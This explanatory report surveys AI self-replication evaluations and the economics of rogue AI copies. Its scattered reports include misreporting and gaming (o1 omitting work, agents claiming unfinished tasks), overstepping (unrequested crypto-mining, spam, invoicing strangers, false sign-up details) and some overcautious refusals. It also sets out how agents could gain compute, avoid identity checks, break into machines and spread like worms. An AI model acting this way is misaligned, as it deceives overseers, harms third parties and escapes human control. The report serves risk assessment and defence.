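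### Credit for partial progress

Google DeepMind's self-proliferation tests of 2024 included a way to tell a near miss from a hopeless failure. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, a later re-implementation of the tests, lists the ten tasks:

- setting up an email account
- installing a model
- installing a web-browsing agent
- creating a Bitcoin wallet
- tracking an employee
- building a product
- getting a celebrity endorsement
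- making a model run more efficiently
- distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another
- implementing a research paper

Testers can run each task end to end or test the model on each of the task's milestones separately. If the model fails a milestone in all ten unguided attempts, an expert can guide it. The model then proposes actions at each step, normally 16, ranked from most to least probable, and the expert picks one that makes progress.

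The scoring converts this help into bits, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no answer. If the expert picks the action ranked *i*, the charge is

$$\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big)$$

The model's first choice counts as 1 bit, its second as about 2.6 and its sixteenth as about 8.1. A low total means the model was already likely to choose the right actions.

*Gemma 2* gives the results for three Google models.

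| Model | Tasks completed end to end | Tasks with every milestone passed | Milestones passed | Expert help needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 16 of 45 (36%) | 13,026 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11,046 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 12,462 bits |

The three models look identical on end-to-end runs alone, but the milestones show a clear difference between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also needed 15 per cent less help. None of the three was close to working independently, and Gemma 2 27B could not complete even the easiest task, the Bitcoin wallet.

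Gemini 1.5 Pro passed every milestone on two tasks but completed neither end to end. It may have struggled to carry its work from one step to the next, but chance could also explain the result. A model that passes each of four steps half the time will rarely pass all four in a row.

Both kinds of partial credit have weaknesses. Milestones are based on a particular route, so a model that did the task another way could fail a step it did not need. The bit count adds at least one bit for each guided step, however obvious. Adding ten trivial steps to a task would therefore raise the total by at least ten bits without making the task noticeably harder. The totals are useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but nobody can convert them into a chance of success.

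Pan and colleagues review similar tests by other companies, which recorded similar failures. Google DeepMind described agents that got stuck in loops and invented information. Anthropic's Claude 3 models had a few partial successes, none of them reliable, and failed mostly because they gave up too easily, debugged poorly, invented information and made simple mistakes. OpenAI set its o1 models two main tasks related to replication, and no version passed either, although the models did well on smaller subtasks. Automatic grading alone would have passed some o1 runs in which staff who read the records found that the model had quietly left out major parts of the work. Several times it had installed an easier model than the one the task specified.

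According to Pan and colleagues' comparison, agents in the METR, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tests had to install a small open-weight model, either GPT-J or Mistral 7B, rather than their own weights. This is a fair test of installation skill. But the small model might not be able to repeat the installation, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the copies could make further copies.

Pan and colleagues also argue that the companies' tests probably underestimated their models, and that the companies published too little about their scaffolds for outsiders to check. They support this with their own end-to-end experiment, in which open-weight models that were generally weaker than o1 copied themselves to a prepared machine. The tasks were not identical to OpenAI's, so the experiment does not prove that o1 could have passed OpenAI's tests, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's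 failure on a company's test as a firm upper limit on its abilities.

### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, was a much larger set of component tests. It divided autonomous replication into four domains, with 86 tasks in 20 families. Some families have variants of differing difficulty. AISI's announcement gives the number of tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another, but the paper's abstract gives 86.

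The tests ran in sandboxes and, where possible, used simulated versions of services such as payment processors and cloud providers. The table lists an example from each domain and the broad result in early 2025.

| Domain | Example task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Move a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Success against simple security, difficulty with more realistic defences |
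| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a cloud computing account | Strong on cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments, complete failure on identity checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Install a model and agent across a network, then see whether the copy can do the same | Weak |
| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines, to a fixed specification | Weak, especially at setting up lasting deployments from scratch |

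Models generally did well where an interface was clearly defined, as on a cloud provider's website. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They could also write programs that spread by themselves, as ordinary worms do. The example in the third row is one of the few component tests that include part of the loop, because the copy has to make another copy.

The best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. It had a pass@10 score above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 for the hardest variants.

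### What ten attempts can hide

Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@10} = 1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

A model with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt fails all ten with probability 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent, so its pass@10 is about 89 per cent. A pass@10 of 50 per cent requires a success rate of only about 6.7 per cent per attempt.

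This makes pass@10 useful as an early warning, since it detects an ability well before the ability becomes reliable. How well it predicts what an agent could do in practice depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. If an installation fails, an agent can usually try again, losing only some time and server rent, but a failed attempt to move weights out of a company may alert the security team, who may prevent another attempt.

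The difference becomes very large over a sequence. Suppose a model has a pass@10 of exactly 50 per cent in each of the four domains, and success in one does not affect the odds in the next. It completes the sequence about 6 per cent of the time if it gets ten attempts at each stage, but only about once in 50,000 times if it gets one. A real agent would be somewhere between the two, able to retry some stages easily and others not at all.

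Average success rates can also mislead, because they don't show whether a model is unreliable at every task in a family or unable to do some of them. If a model succeeds on 40 per cent of its attempts at one of two tasks and can't do the other, its average success rate is 20 per cent. Its average pass@10 is about 50 per cent, because repeating a task it can't do never helps. If it succeeded on 20 per cent of its attempts at each task, its pass@10 would be about 89 per cent.

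### How many models AISI tested

The paper's abstract mentions five frontier models (the most advanced at the time), while AISI's announcement mentions seven. The *RepliBench* page on TakeOverBench, a website that tracks scores on tests of dangerous abilities, probably explains the difference, since it lists seven models and credits the figures to the paper.

| Model | Released | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
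| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 13% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 28% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 60% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 52% |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 68% |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were already old by 2025, so the five models in the abstract are most likely the others in the table. Newer models generally scored higher, but OpenAI's o3-mini scored below GPT-4o, which the company had released eight months earlier.

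### Weak spots in 2025

Some failures on RepliBench may not reflect a lack of ability. AISI saw models report finishing a task without having done anything, end their runs early, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. Some noticed that their environment was simulated and then refused to continue. The scores may therefore understate what a model could do with its refusals removed.

AISI named three main remaining obstacles: identity checks, realistic defences around model weights, and setting up robust, lasting deployments from scratch. Defences around weights are irrelevant to an open-weight model, and identity checks matter less to a system that can use cryptocurrency or a human helper. AISI also expected models to score substantially higher on its identity-check task, because companies had released better image generators since the tests. Lasting deployment is the most serious obstacle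 of the three, because every copy has to keep running, regardless of where its weights and money come from.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives newer results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench families. The best model from early 2023 had succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on these, and by summer 2025 two frontier models had passed 60 per cent. These percentages are on a different scale from the overall scores above, where GPT-4, also from early 2023, has 28 per cent. The fall from 68 per cent in February 2025 to a little over 60 in the summer therefore does not show that the best models got worse.

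In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were still strongest at obtaining compute and money, and still struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions, where they would need to complete several actions in sequence undetected.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a model with a perfect RepliBench score might not be able to replicate. The benchmark's tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that RepliBench never joins them into a single sequence.

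AISI's list of blog posts up to late October 2026 includes no later RepliBench results. The latest published scores therefore come from models that were more than a year old by December 2026, so they can't show whether current models still struggle to keep their copies running.

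## Getting money, accounts and compute

In the RepliBench tests of early 2025, agents did well on cloud providers' websites and failed every identity check, but many of the companies they dealt with were simulated. Since then, several groups have let agents trade with real customers for real money. Their results give a first, rough measure of whether a copy could earn enough to cover its running costs.

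### Three routes to compute

An agent can pay for compute, receive it from somebody, or take it without permission.

| Route | What the agent needs | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Paying | Income, a means of payment, an account, and a supplier with processors to spare | Banks, payment companies, and suppliers that check their customers |
| Receiving access | A person or company willing to provide it | The provider, by withdrawing it |
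| Taking it | A way into someone else's machines, or access it already has | The owner, by securing and monitoring the machines |

Paying suppliers works best for a long-lived population, because they have little reason to look closely at a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints. But the agent has to keep earning money, and it depends on several companies, any of which can refuse to serve it.

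An agent might get access to accounts and compute from a criminal who launches it, a user who lends it an account, or a company that uses it for ordinary work. That person or company pays the bill and has already passed any identity checks, so the agent needs no identity documents. They can also cut off the agent's access, and would probably want to if they discovered that it was installing copies of itself.

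An agent that steals compute pays no rent, so almost any income leaves a surplus. But suitable machines are scarce, because most ordinary computers lack the memory to run a capable model and the owners of expensive processors tend to notice unauthorized use. An agent already running inside a company may not need to break in. One such agent mined cryptocurrency on its developer's processors without being asked to.

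A population could combine the routes, for example by starting on a server that a person paid for and then using its earnings to rent more.

### The accounts of a single copy

Let *v* be what a copy earns per day after expenses such as advertising, and *c* what it costs per day to run, which is mostly rent for processors. Let *k* be the cost of setting up another copy, including deposits and failed installations. If the copies put their whole surplus into new copies, and nobody removes any, their number grows each day by the fraction

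$$g = \frac{v - c}{k}$$

The following figures are illustrative. Eight processors at $2 an hour each cost $384 a day. If they host four copies, on two processors each, a copy costs $96 a day to run. A copy that earns $120 a day has $24 left over, and with *k* at $240 the population grows by 10 per cent a day and doubles in about 7 days. If each copy earns only $90 a day, it loses $6 a day, and the operation shrinks as its savings run out.

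Renting processors now costs more than that. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October price of an H100, a common Nvidia processor, at $2.74 an hour in an index of transactions and at a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At $2.74, the eight processors cost about $526 a day, or $132 per copy. The copy earning $120 a day now loses about $12, and it would have to earn about $156 to restore 10 per cent growth.

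Prices also change quickly. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100 rental price on one trading platform rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. A copy earning $140 a day would have made a surplus of about $11 a day at the start of that month, enough for the population to grow by 4.5 per cent a day. By the end of the month it would have been losing about $17 a day, even if defenders had done nothing.

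Dividing *k* by the surplus gives the time a copy needs to pay for its replacement, which is ten days in the first example. If copies survive for less time than that on average, the population shrinks. So a bank or cloud provider can stop the growth by closing accounts fast enough, even if it doesn't spot the agent at sign-up. Making accounts more expensive to set up also helps. If *k* doubled to $480, the growth rate would halve and a copy would need 20 days to pay for its replacement.

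A larger copy, such as a 1-terabyte model on thirteen processors, would cost about $855 a day at October's transaction price, or $312,000 a year, which is more than most skilled jobs pay. It could work round the clock, but it would need a steady supply of well-paid work to cover this.

### A simulated shop

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. On the leaderboard in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first with an average final balance of $15,514.70 over five runs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,181.87. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's page on the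 test.

GPT-6 Astra's profit comes to about $41 a day. A copy paying $132 a day in rent would need to run at least four such machines at once to break even, and somebody would have to stock them. The balances leave out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs reports separately.

Some models recognise the test, which makes the scores harder to trust. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the test from the paper describing it and finished twelfth. It treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as a possible trap. It also bargained weakly and missed wholesale prices by placing only small orders. A few weeks later, the same model outsold two rivals in a trial with real customers, so its low score in the simulation was probably a poor measure of its ability to sell.

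### Real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money at first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which the business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having weeks with a loss. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before promising anything.

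Employees could still talk it into bad deals. The shopkeeper and a second agent acting as its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a future onion delivery, until an employee pointed out that US law forbids such contracts. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an AI-run vending machine into giving away its entire stock. A copy working alone would face customers like these without staff to step in.

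Bigger AI-run shops did no better in 2026. A Slashdot item linking to a local news report from September describes an AI-run store in San Francisco that had no customers and was losing money quickly. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

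A rogue copy would more likely choose an online business with no premises or stock. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes how Bottleneck Labs gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a working phone app with 61 users and told it to grow the business. After 24 hours the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and Bottleneck Labs put the loss at $447.

The same company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports no revenue apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. The agents spent about $360 on purchases, and running the models cost about $2,800, or $133 per agent per day. That daily cost is almost exactly the rent of a small copy in the worked example, even though most of the agents chose to sleep most of the time.

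The agents relied heavily on spam to find customers. They sent 2,797 emails, and one agent wrote to job seekers so often that a recipient complained on a public forum. Another billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. The company halted the run and canceled the invoices because of complaints, which suggests that crude dishonesty can end a business within days.

In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which Andon Labs published in December 2026, agents made some sales. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, says the rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers could not get just by asking a chatbot.

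| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Losses ranged from $18 for the most cautious business to $503 for a same-day printer of funeral programmes, and totalled $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by spending very little, and it turned paying customers away because it read the delivery rule too literally.

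Claude Fable 5.2 was closer to covering its expenses than the table suggests. All its sales came through Google advertisements, and 1.7 per cent of clicks led to a purchase, against about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At that higher rate, the same spending would have brought in about $1,640 against expenses of about $1,710, not counting compute. The sample is small, with five businesses over three days before Christmas, but a fairly ordinary improvement in selling would bring *v* to just below zero. A copy needs *v* to exceed *c*.

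### Freelance work

An AI could earn money by freelancing, without having to invent a product. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI released in February 2025, measured the dollar value of models' work on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed tasks worth about $400,000 of a possible $1 million. But no client paid it, and it did not have to win the jobs. The result is also nearly two years old.

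The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. It contains 240 real projects worth more than $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. The best score when the index came out, less than a year earlier, was 2.5 per cent.

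Whether a 15.8 per cent success rate would be profitable depends on the price of a project and the cost of an attempt. Scale AI, which helped create the index, puts the median project at $200 and about 11.5 hours of human work. If clients paid only for work of professional quality, an attempt at a $200 project would earn about $32 on average. A few expensive projects raise the mean price to about $583, which implies about $92 per attempt. The mean is the better guide to income here because models did not fail more often on projects that took people longer.

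The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Claude Fable 5. Most attempts stayed under the cap, so the average cost may have been close to $92. The charges also include the developer's profit margin, which a copy running its own weights would not pay. So a model of this quality might roughly break even on freelance projects if it were given an unlimited supply of them.

A freelancer also has to find clients, win their trust and get paid. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that even high scores on tests like this one would not imply that AI could do a whole digital job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, in which none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

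An unsupervised copy would also have to judge its own work. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human judges with an AI agent, the agent passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges had passed 6.25 per cent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its own crude 3D model. A freelancer who delivers such work, thinking it acceptable, will soon get bad reviews and refund claims.

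### How much people helped

| Trial | What people supplied | What people did during or after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | A simulated machine, storage, email and card payments | Nothing |
| Project Vend, second phase | The shop, its tools, and colleagues as customers | Approved purchases, delivered and shelved goods, rescued bad deals |
| Bottleneck Labs' app business | A finished app, its users, a computer, a bank account and a card | Ended the run after 24 hours |
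| Bottleneck Labs' seven businesses | Cash, computers, and accounts for banking, payments and email | Halted runs and cancelled invoices after complaints |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Cash, a bank account, a card, payment processing and web hosting | The rules allowed no help, but GPT-6.2 Astra filed 21 requests for it |
| Remote Labor Index | Briefs, files, and a computer with over 30 professional programs | Judged the finished work |

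In every online trial with real money, a person or company had arranged the agent's bank account in advance. The trials therefore provide a good deal of evidence about agents' ability to sell, but very little about their ability to open accounts.

### Identity and payment checks

An AI agent doing business on its own would face several checks. Banks ask for identity documents and often a live picture of the customer's face. Payment companies ask who owns or controls the businesses whose card payments they handle. Cloud providers usually ask for a working card and may limit how many powerful processors a new customer can rent.

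Companies keep watching for fraud after an agent passes their checks. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, email providers used ordinary spam controls to cap or block the agents that sent the most messages. The providers didn't need to know that the senders were AIs.

A model's willingness to lie can affect how much it gets done without human help. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to do so, calling it "a false statement about identity", and GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Gemini 4 Neon was the most independent of the three and finished tasks that the others passed to a person. These refusals would offer little protection if somebody trained the model not to refuse.

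Cryptocurrency removes one barrier, since anyone can create a wallet without proving their identity to a bank. The models tested in RepliBench were already good at cryptocurrency payments in early 2025. But most clients and shoppers pay by card or bank transfer, so an agent that earns money from them still needs an account to receive it. Exchanges that turn ordinary money into cryptocurrency often check identities as well. Many cryptocurrencies also record every payment publicly, which helps investigators trace an agent's payments once they have linked a wallet to it.

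Some customers report renting servers with eight H100s from smaller suppliers without any identity check. Avoiding the largest cloud companies need not cost more. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article by the processor marketplace Akash, advertises an H100 there for $2.73 an hour, while the most expensive eight-processor servers at the largest providers reach about $12.29 an hour per processor. An agent that could pay in cryptocurrency and rent from a supplier that didn't check identity could therefore spend its money without an identity check, though it might still face one when earning it. The supplier could still close the account after a complaint.

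An AI with money may also be unable to rent compute because other customers have already taken it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in early 2026 suppliers had sold out of every type of processor available for rent on demand. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. At the March price, a one-year contract for eight H100s costs about $165,000, and a supplier is likely to ask a stranger questions before agreeing to a contract that large.

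### Is paying for compute easy to stop?

Some researchers think crime is hard to prevent but it is comparatively easy to stop an AI from paying for compute, because a government could require the fairly small number of companies with large data centres to check their customers. At October's price, a thousand of the small copies in the worked example would occupy 2,000 processors and cost about $132,000 a day to run, and those companies could look for use and spending on that scale.

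Others reply that an agent with money could pay people to buy or rent processors for it elsewhere, including the graphics cards in gaming computers. Even if the United States and its allies imposed strict checks, another country might keep looser ones to attract business.

Customer checks at the main suppliers would probably limit rogue copies to a small share of the world's compute. Eliminating them this way would mean stopping every purchase of even a single server, which would require checks on thousands of small sellers and private owners in many countries. The effect of the checks also depends on whether anyone enforces them. A supplier that currently rents to strangers would lose customers by asking for documents, so it has little reason to start unless the law requires it.

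The worked example suggests that suppliers and payment companies could stop some copies from replacing themselves without blocking every purchase. A copy with a surplus of $24 a day needs ten days to pay for its replacement, and one with a surplus of $8 a day needs a month. Reliably closing suspicious accounts within a week would stop both, even if none were blocked at sign-up. But a highly profitable copy, with a surplus of $240 a day, could pay for its replacement in one day.

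### More copies, less income each

The growth formula treats *v* as fixed, but income per copy would probably fall as the copies multiplied. Copies of one model have the same strengths, so they will tend to pick the same lines of work. Suppose a niche pays $12,000 a day in total, however many copies share it. If each copy costs $132 a day to run, the niche can support about 91 copies. The population could grow further only by finding new niches, which the first copies may have passed over because they paid less.

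Advertising makes this worse. All twelve sales in Make Me a Million-Bench came through Google ads, and Google sells ad space by auction. Hundreds of copies selling the same service would bid against one another for the same customers and drive up their own expenses.

Copies of a model might agree not to compete with each other, but AI sellers have not been good at keeping such agreements. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version of the vending test in which three different models ran rival machines on the same street and could email one another. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Copies of a single model might trust each other more, but that test did not include copies.

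Competition from lawful users of AI is probably a bigger limit. Once a model can do a kind of freelance work reliably, any company can use the same model to offer that work, and the price will fall towards the cost of running it. A rogue copy would have no obvious advantage over these companies. It would pay at least as much rent, and it would sometimes lose accounts. Better models therefore raise *v* for a while, then lower it as everyone else adopts them. A copy could avoid this problem by stealing compute, or by earning money from fraud and extortion, where lawful companies do not compete. Those activities are also the most likely to bring complaints and police attention, which would give a copy less time to pay for its replacement.

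## Copying itself to new machines

An agent that can pay for a server still has to get a working copy of itself running on it. In its 2025 RepliBench tests, AISI split this step into separate tasks and found models weak at it. Four other research groups have tested the step from start to finish. One gave its agents access to the new machine, while the other three had their agents break into machines that the researchers had made easy to enter. All four groups told their agents to spread, so the results show whether agents can copy themselves but not whether they would try to without being told.

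### Copying with access supplied

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, built 32 agents that shared one scaffold but ran on different open-weight models, released between May 2024 and January 2025. Each agent worked inside a container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The researchers instructed each agent to make a running copy of itself in a second container, and included the passkey for obtaining that container in the instruction.

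The agent had to use the passkey, move its files across, install missing software, and start the model and then the agent program. Each agent made ten attempts without human help. Models with more than 30 billion weights had two hours per attempt and smaller ones had 40 minutes, mainly because large files take longer to move.

Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The two best, which used Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, succeeded in seven of ten attempts, and a Qwen model with about 14 billion weights succeeded in three. Success rose with general ability, and no system scoring below 39 on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, made a copy.

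Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a system's success rate. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. A system that succeeds one time in ten on average will still fail all ten attempts about 35 per cent of the time, so some of the 21 systems that never made a copy might have made one with more attempts.

Pan and colleagues argue that this is self-replication because the agent copied its own model and scaffold, and the copy had the potential to repeat the process, but this label is disputed. The agents did very little to obtain the new machine. An agent passed the first milestone, "resource acquisition", by submitting a passkey given in its instructions. The folder it had to copy already contained scripts for starting the model. Both containers were on one physical server, so unplugging that server would have stopped both the original and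 the copy. The experiment ended at the first copy and did not test whether that copy could make another.

The free access in the experiment is unrealistic for an agent that steals compute, because it would have to get past the owner's defences. An agent that pays for compute is in much the same position as the agents in the experiment, because a hosting company gives its customers a login and a machine with suitable processors. For a paying agent, the experiment covers most of the installation stage, and the harder problems are earning the money and opening the account.

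Pan and colleagues also had the agents try to copy themselves to machines that lacked software tools, had restricted network access or had too little disk space. Some attempts still succeeded, so the agents were doing more than following a fixed set of steps.

### Breaking in first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Palisade Research gave its agents no passkey, so they had to break into a second machine on an isolated network before setting up a working model there. Palisade tracked four milestones for gaining control of the machine and four for copying the model: finding its files, moving the weights, starting the model, and getting an answer from it. A run succeeded if the copy answered.

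The whole study, published in May 2026, included more than 1,000 runs. The table gives the results against the first target. Palisade's headline rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, so the last column includes them.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
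| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The column with the higher rate is the better guide for open-weight models such as Qwen, because anyone who downloads them can train their refusals away. For Claude and GPT, whose weights Anthropic and OpenAI keep private, the lower rate is closer to what an ordinary user would have seen with the same instructions. Neither rate is very stable, because refusals were erratic. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 62 per cent of runs against the first target, none against the second and 78 per cent in the third round.

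This table shows how many Claude runs, excluding refusals, reached each of the four copying milestones, and therefore which part of the job improved.

| Model | Released | Runs | Found the files | Moved the weights | Started the model | Got an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 35 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

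Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 all took control of the target machine in nearly every run. Opus 4 usually failed to move the weights there. Opus 4.5 moved them and often started the model, but rarely got a response from it. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, usually completed all of these steps. The later models were better at installing a copy, an ability that RepliBench had found to be weak in early 2025.

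The open-weight models divided the work between two agents, one to break in and a helper to copy the model. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 30 runs but launched the helper in only 15 of them. Nine of those helpers transferred the weights, and all nine produced a working copy. Palisade attributes most of the later failures to slow transfers and to the model filling its context window, problems that a better scaffold could probably reduce.

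Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a download of about 119 gigabytes, instead of copying themselves. Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate therefore measures how well it installs another developer's model. The installed Qwen model managed the same task in only 19 per cent of runs, so the second generation would be much less capable than the first.

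Palisade next tested whether copies could make copies. A copy that an agent had set up succeeded against a second target in 9 per cent of runs. In the third round the rate was 6 per cent, again without refusals. The targets had different weaknesses, so the falling rate doesn't show that copies get worse. In most of these runs the researchers' software launched each generation from a saved image of an earlier success. When the agents had to launch the next generation themselves, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

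In one run, Palisade rented four servers on three continents, gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first and then left it unattended. The agent broke into the second server, installed itself and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the third server, and the next copy to the fourth. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the run. If each step had a 33 per cent chance of success and the steps were independent, an agent would complete three in a row about once in 27 attempts. The run shows that unattended replication over several generations can happen on weak targets, but it provides little evidence of how often this would happen.

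### A week on a simulated company network

Palisade's agents had a named target and a short task. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm that had no map of the network and was left running for a week. The network was isolated and had 33 virtual machines of the kinds found in an ordinary company, including servers, office computers and small connected devices. Each of the 15 runs started from one infected machine.

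On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70 per cent) and copied itself to 20.4 of them (62 per cent of the network). The copies reached about five generations in a typical run and seven in the longest. Guan and colleagues also write that the worm exploited 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is the 23.1 machines divided by the 31.3 weaknesses identified.

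If the growth rate had been constant, going from one infected machine to about 21 in a week would mean doubling roughly every 38 hours. Growth in a closed network slows as the machines that are easy to infect run out, so the early doubling time may have been shorter.

The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Much of its success came from the scaffold, which kept a record of what the agent had learned, steered it away from approaches that had already failed, and supplied technical information when relevant. Guan and colleagues suspect that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information, and that their judgement was good enough. In the main comparison, they didn't test this by removing parts of the scaffold one at a time, so it remains a hypothesis.

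The clearest sign of adaptation was that the worm read published notices about three vulnerabilities and exploited them, even though they became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. Fixing a few known flaws can stop an ordinary worm, but it may not stop one that can work out another way in.

Many of the 20 copies were incomplete by Pan and colleagues' definition. Small devices can't run a language model, so a copy on one of them sent its queries to an infected machine that could. At the start of each run, the model ran on machines outside the network, which represented an earlier stage of the outbreak. A copy on a camera would therefore stop working if every machine running the model went down, but defenders would have to find all of those machines because the copies automatically switched to another when one failed.

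Individual break-in attempts often failed, but the worm's copies kept returning to difficult machines until something worked. The success rate of a single attempt can therefore understate what a population of copies achieves in a week. Each failure would also give a defender another chance to notice the worm, but this network had no defenders or active defences. The researchers had planted at least one exploitable weakness on every machine, a density they describe as artificial. They did not measure how well the worm would find a few weak machines among many secure ones, and they left out features that would help it hide.

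### Cheap household devices

In these three experiments, running a capable model required expensive processors. If every copy needed such a processor, close supervision of data centres would contain most of a rogue population. On 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026), of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, released *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which examines whether cheap devices could run the copies instead.

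*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers first tested the hardware by splitting Google's Gemma 4, which has 26 billion weights, across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model alone. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a reply of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. The test shows that the boxes can run the model, but not that an AI could set them up, because the researchers did that themselves.

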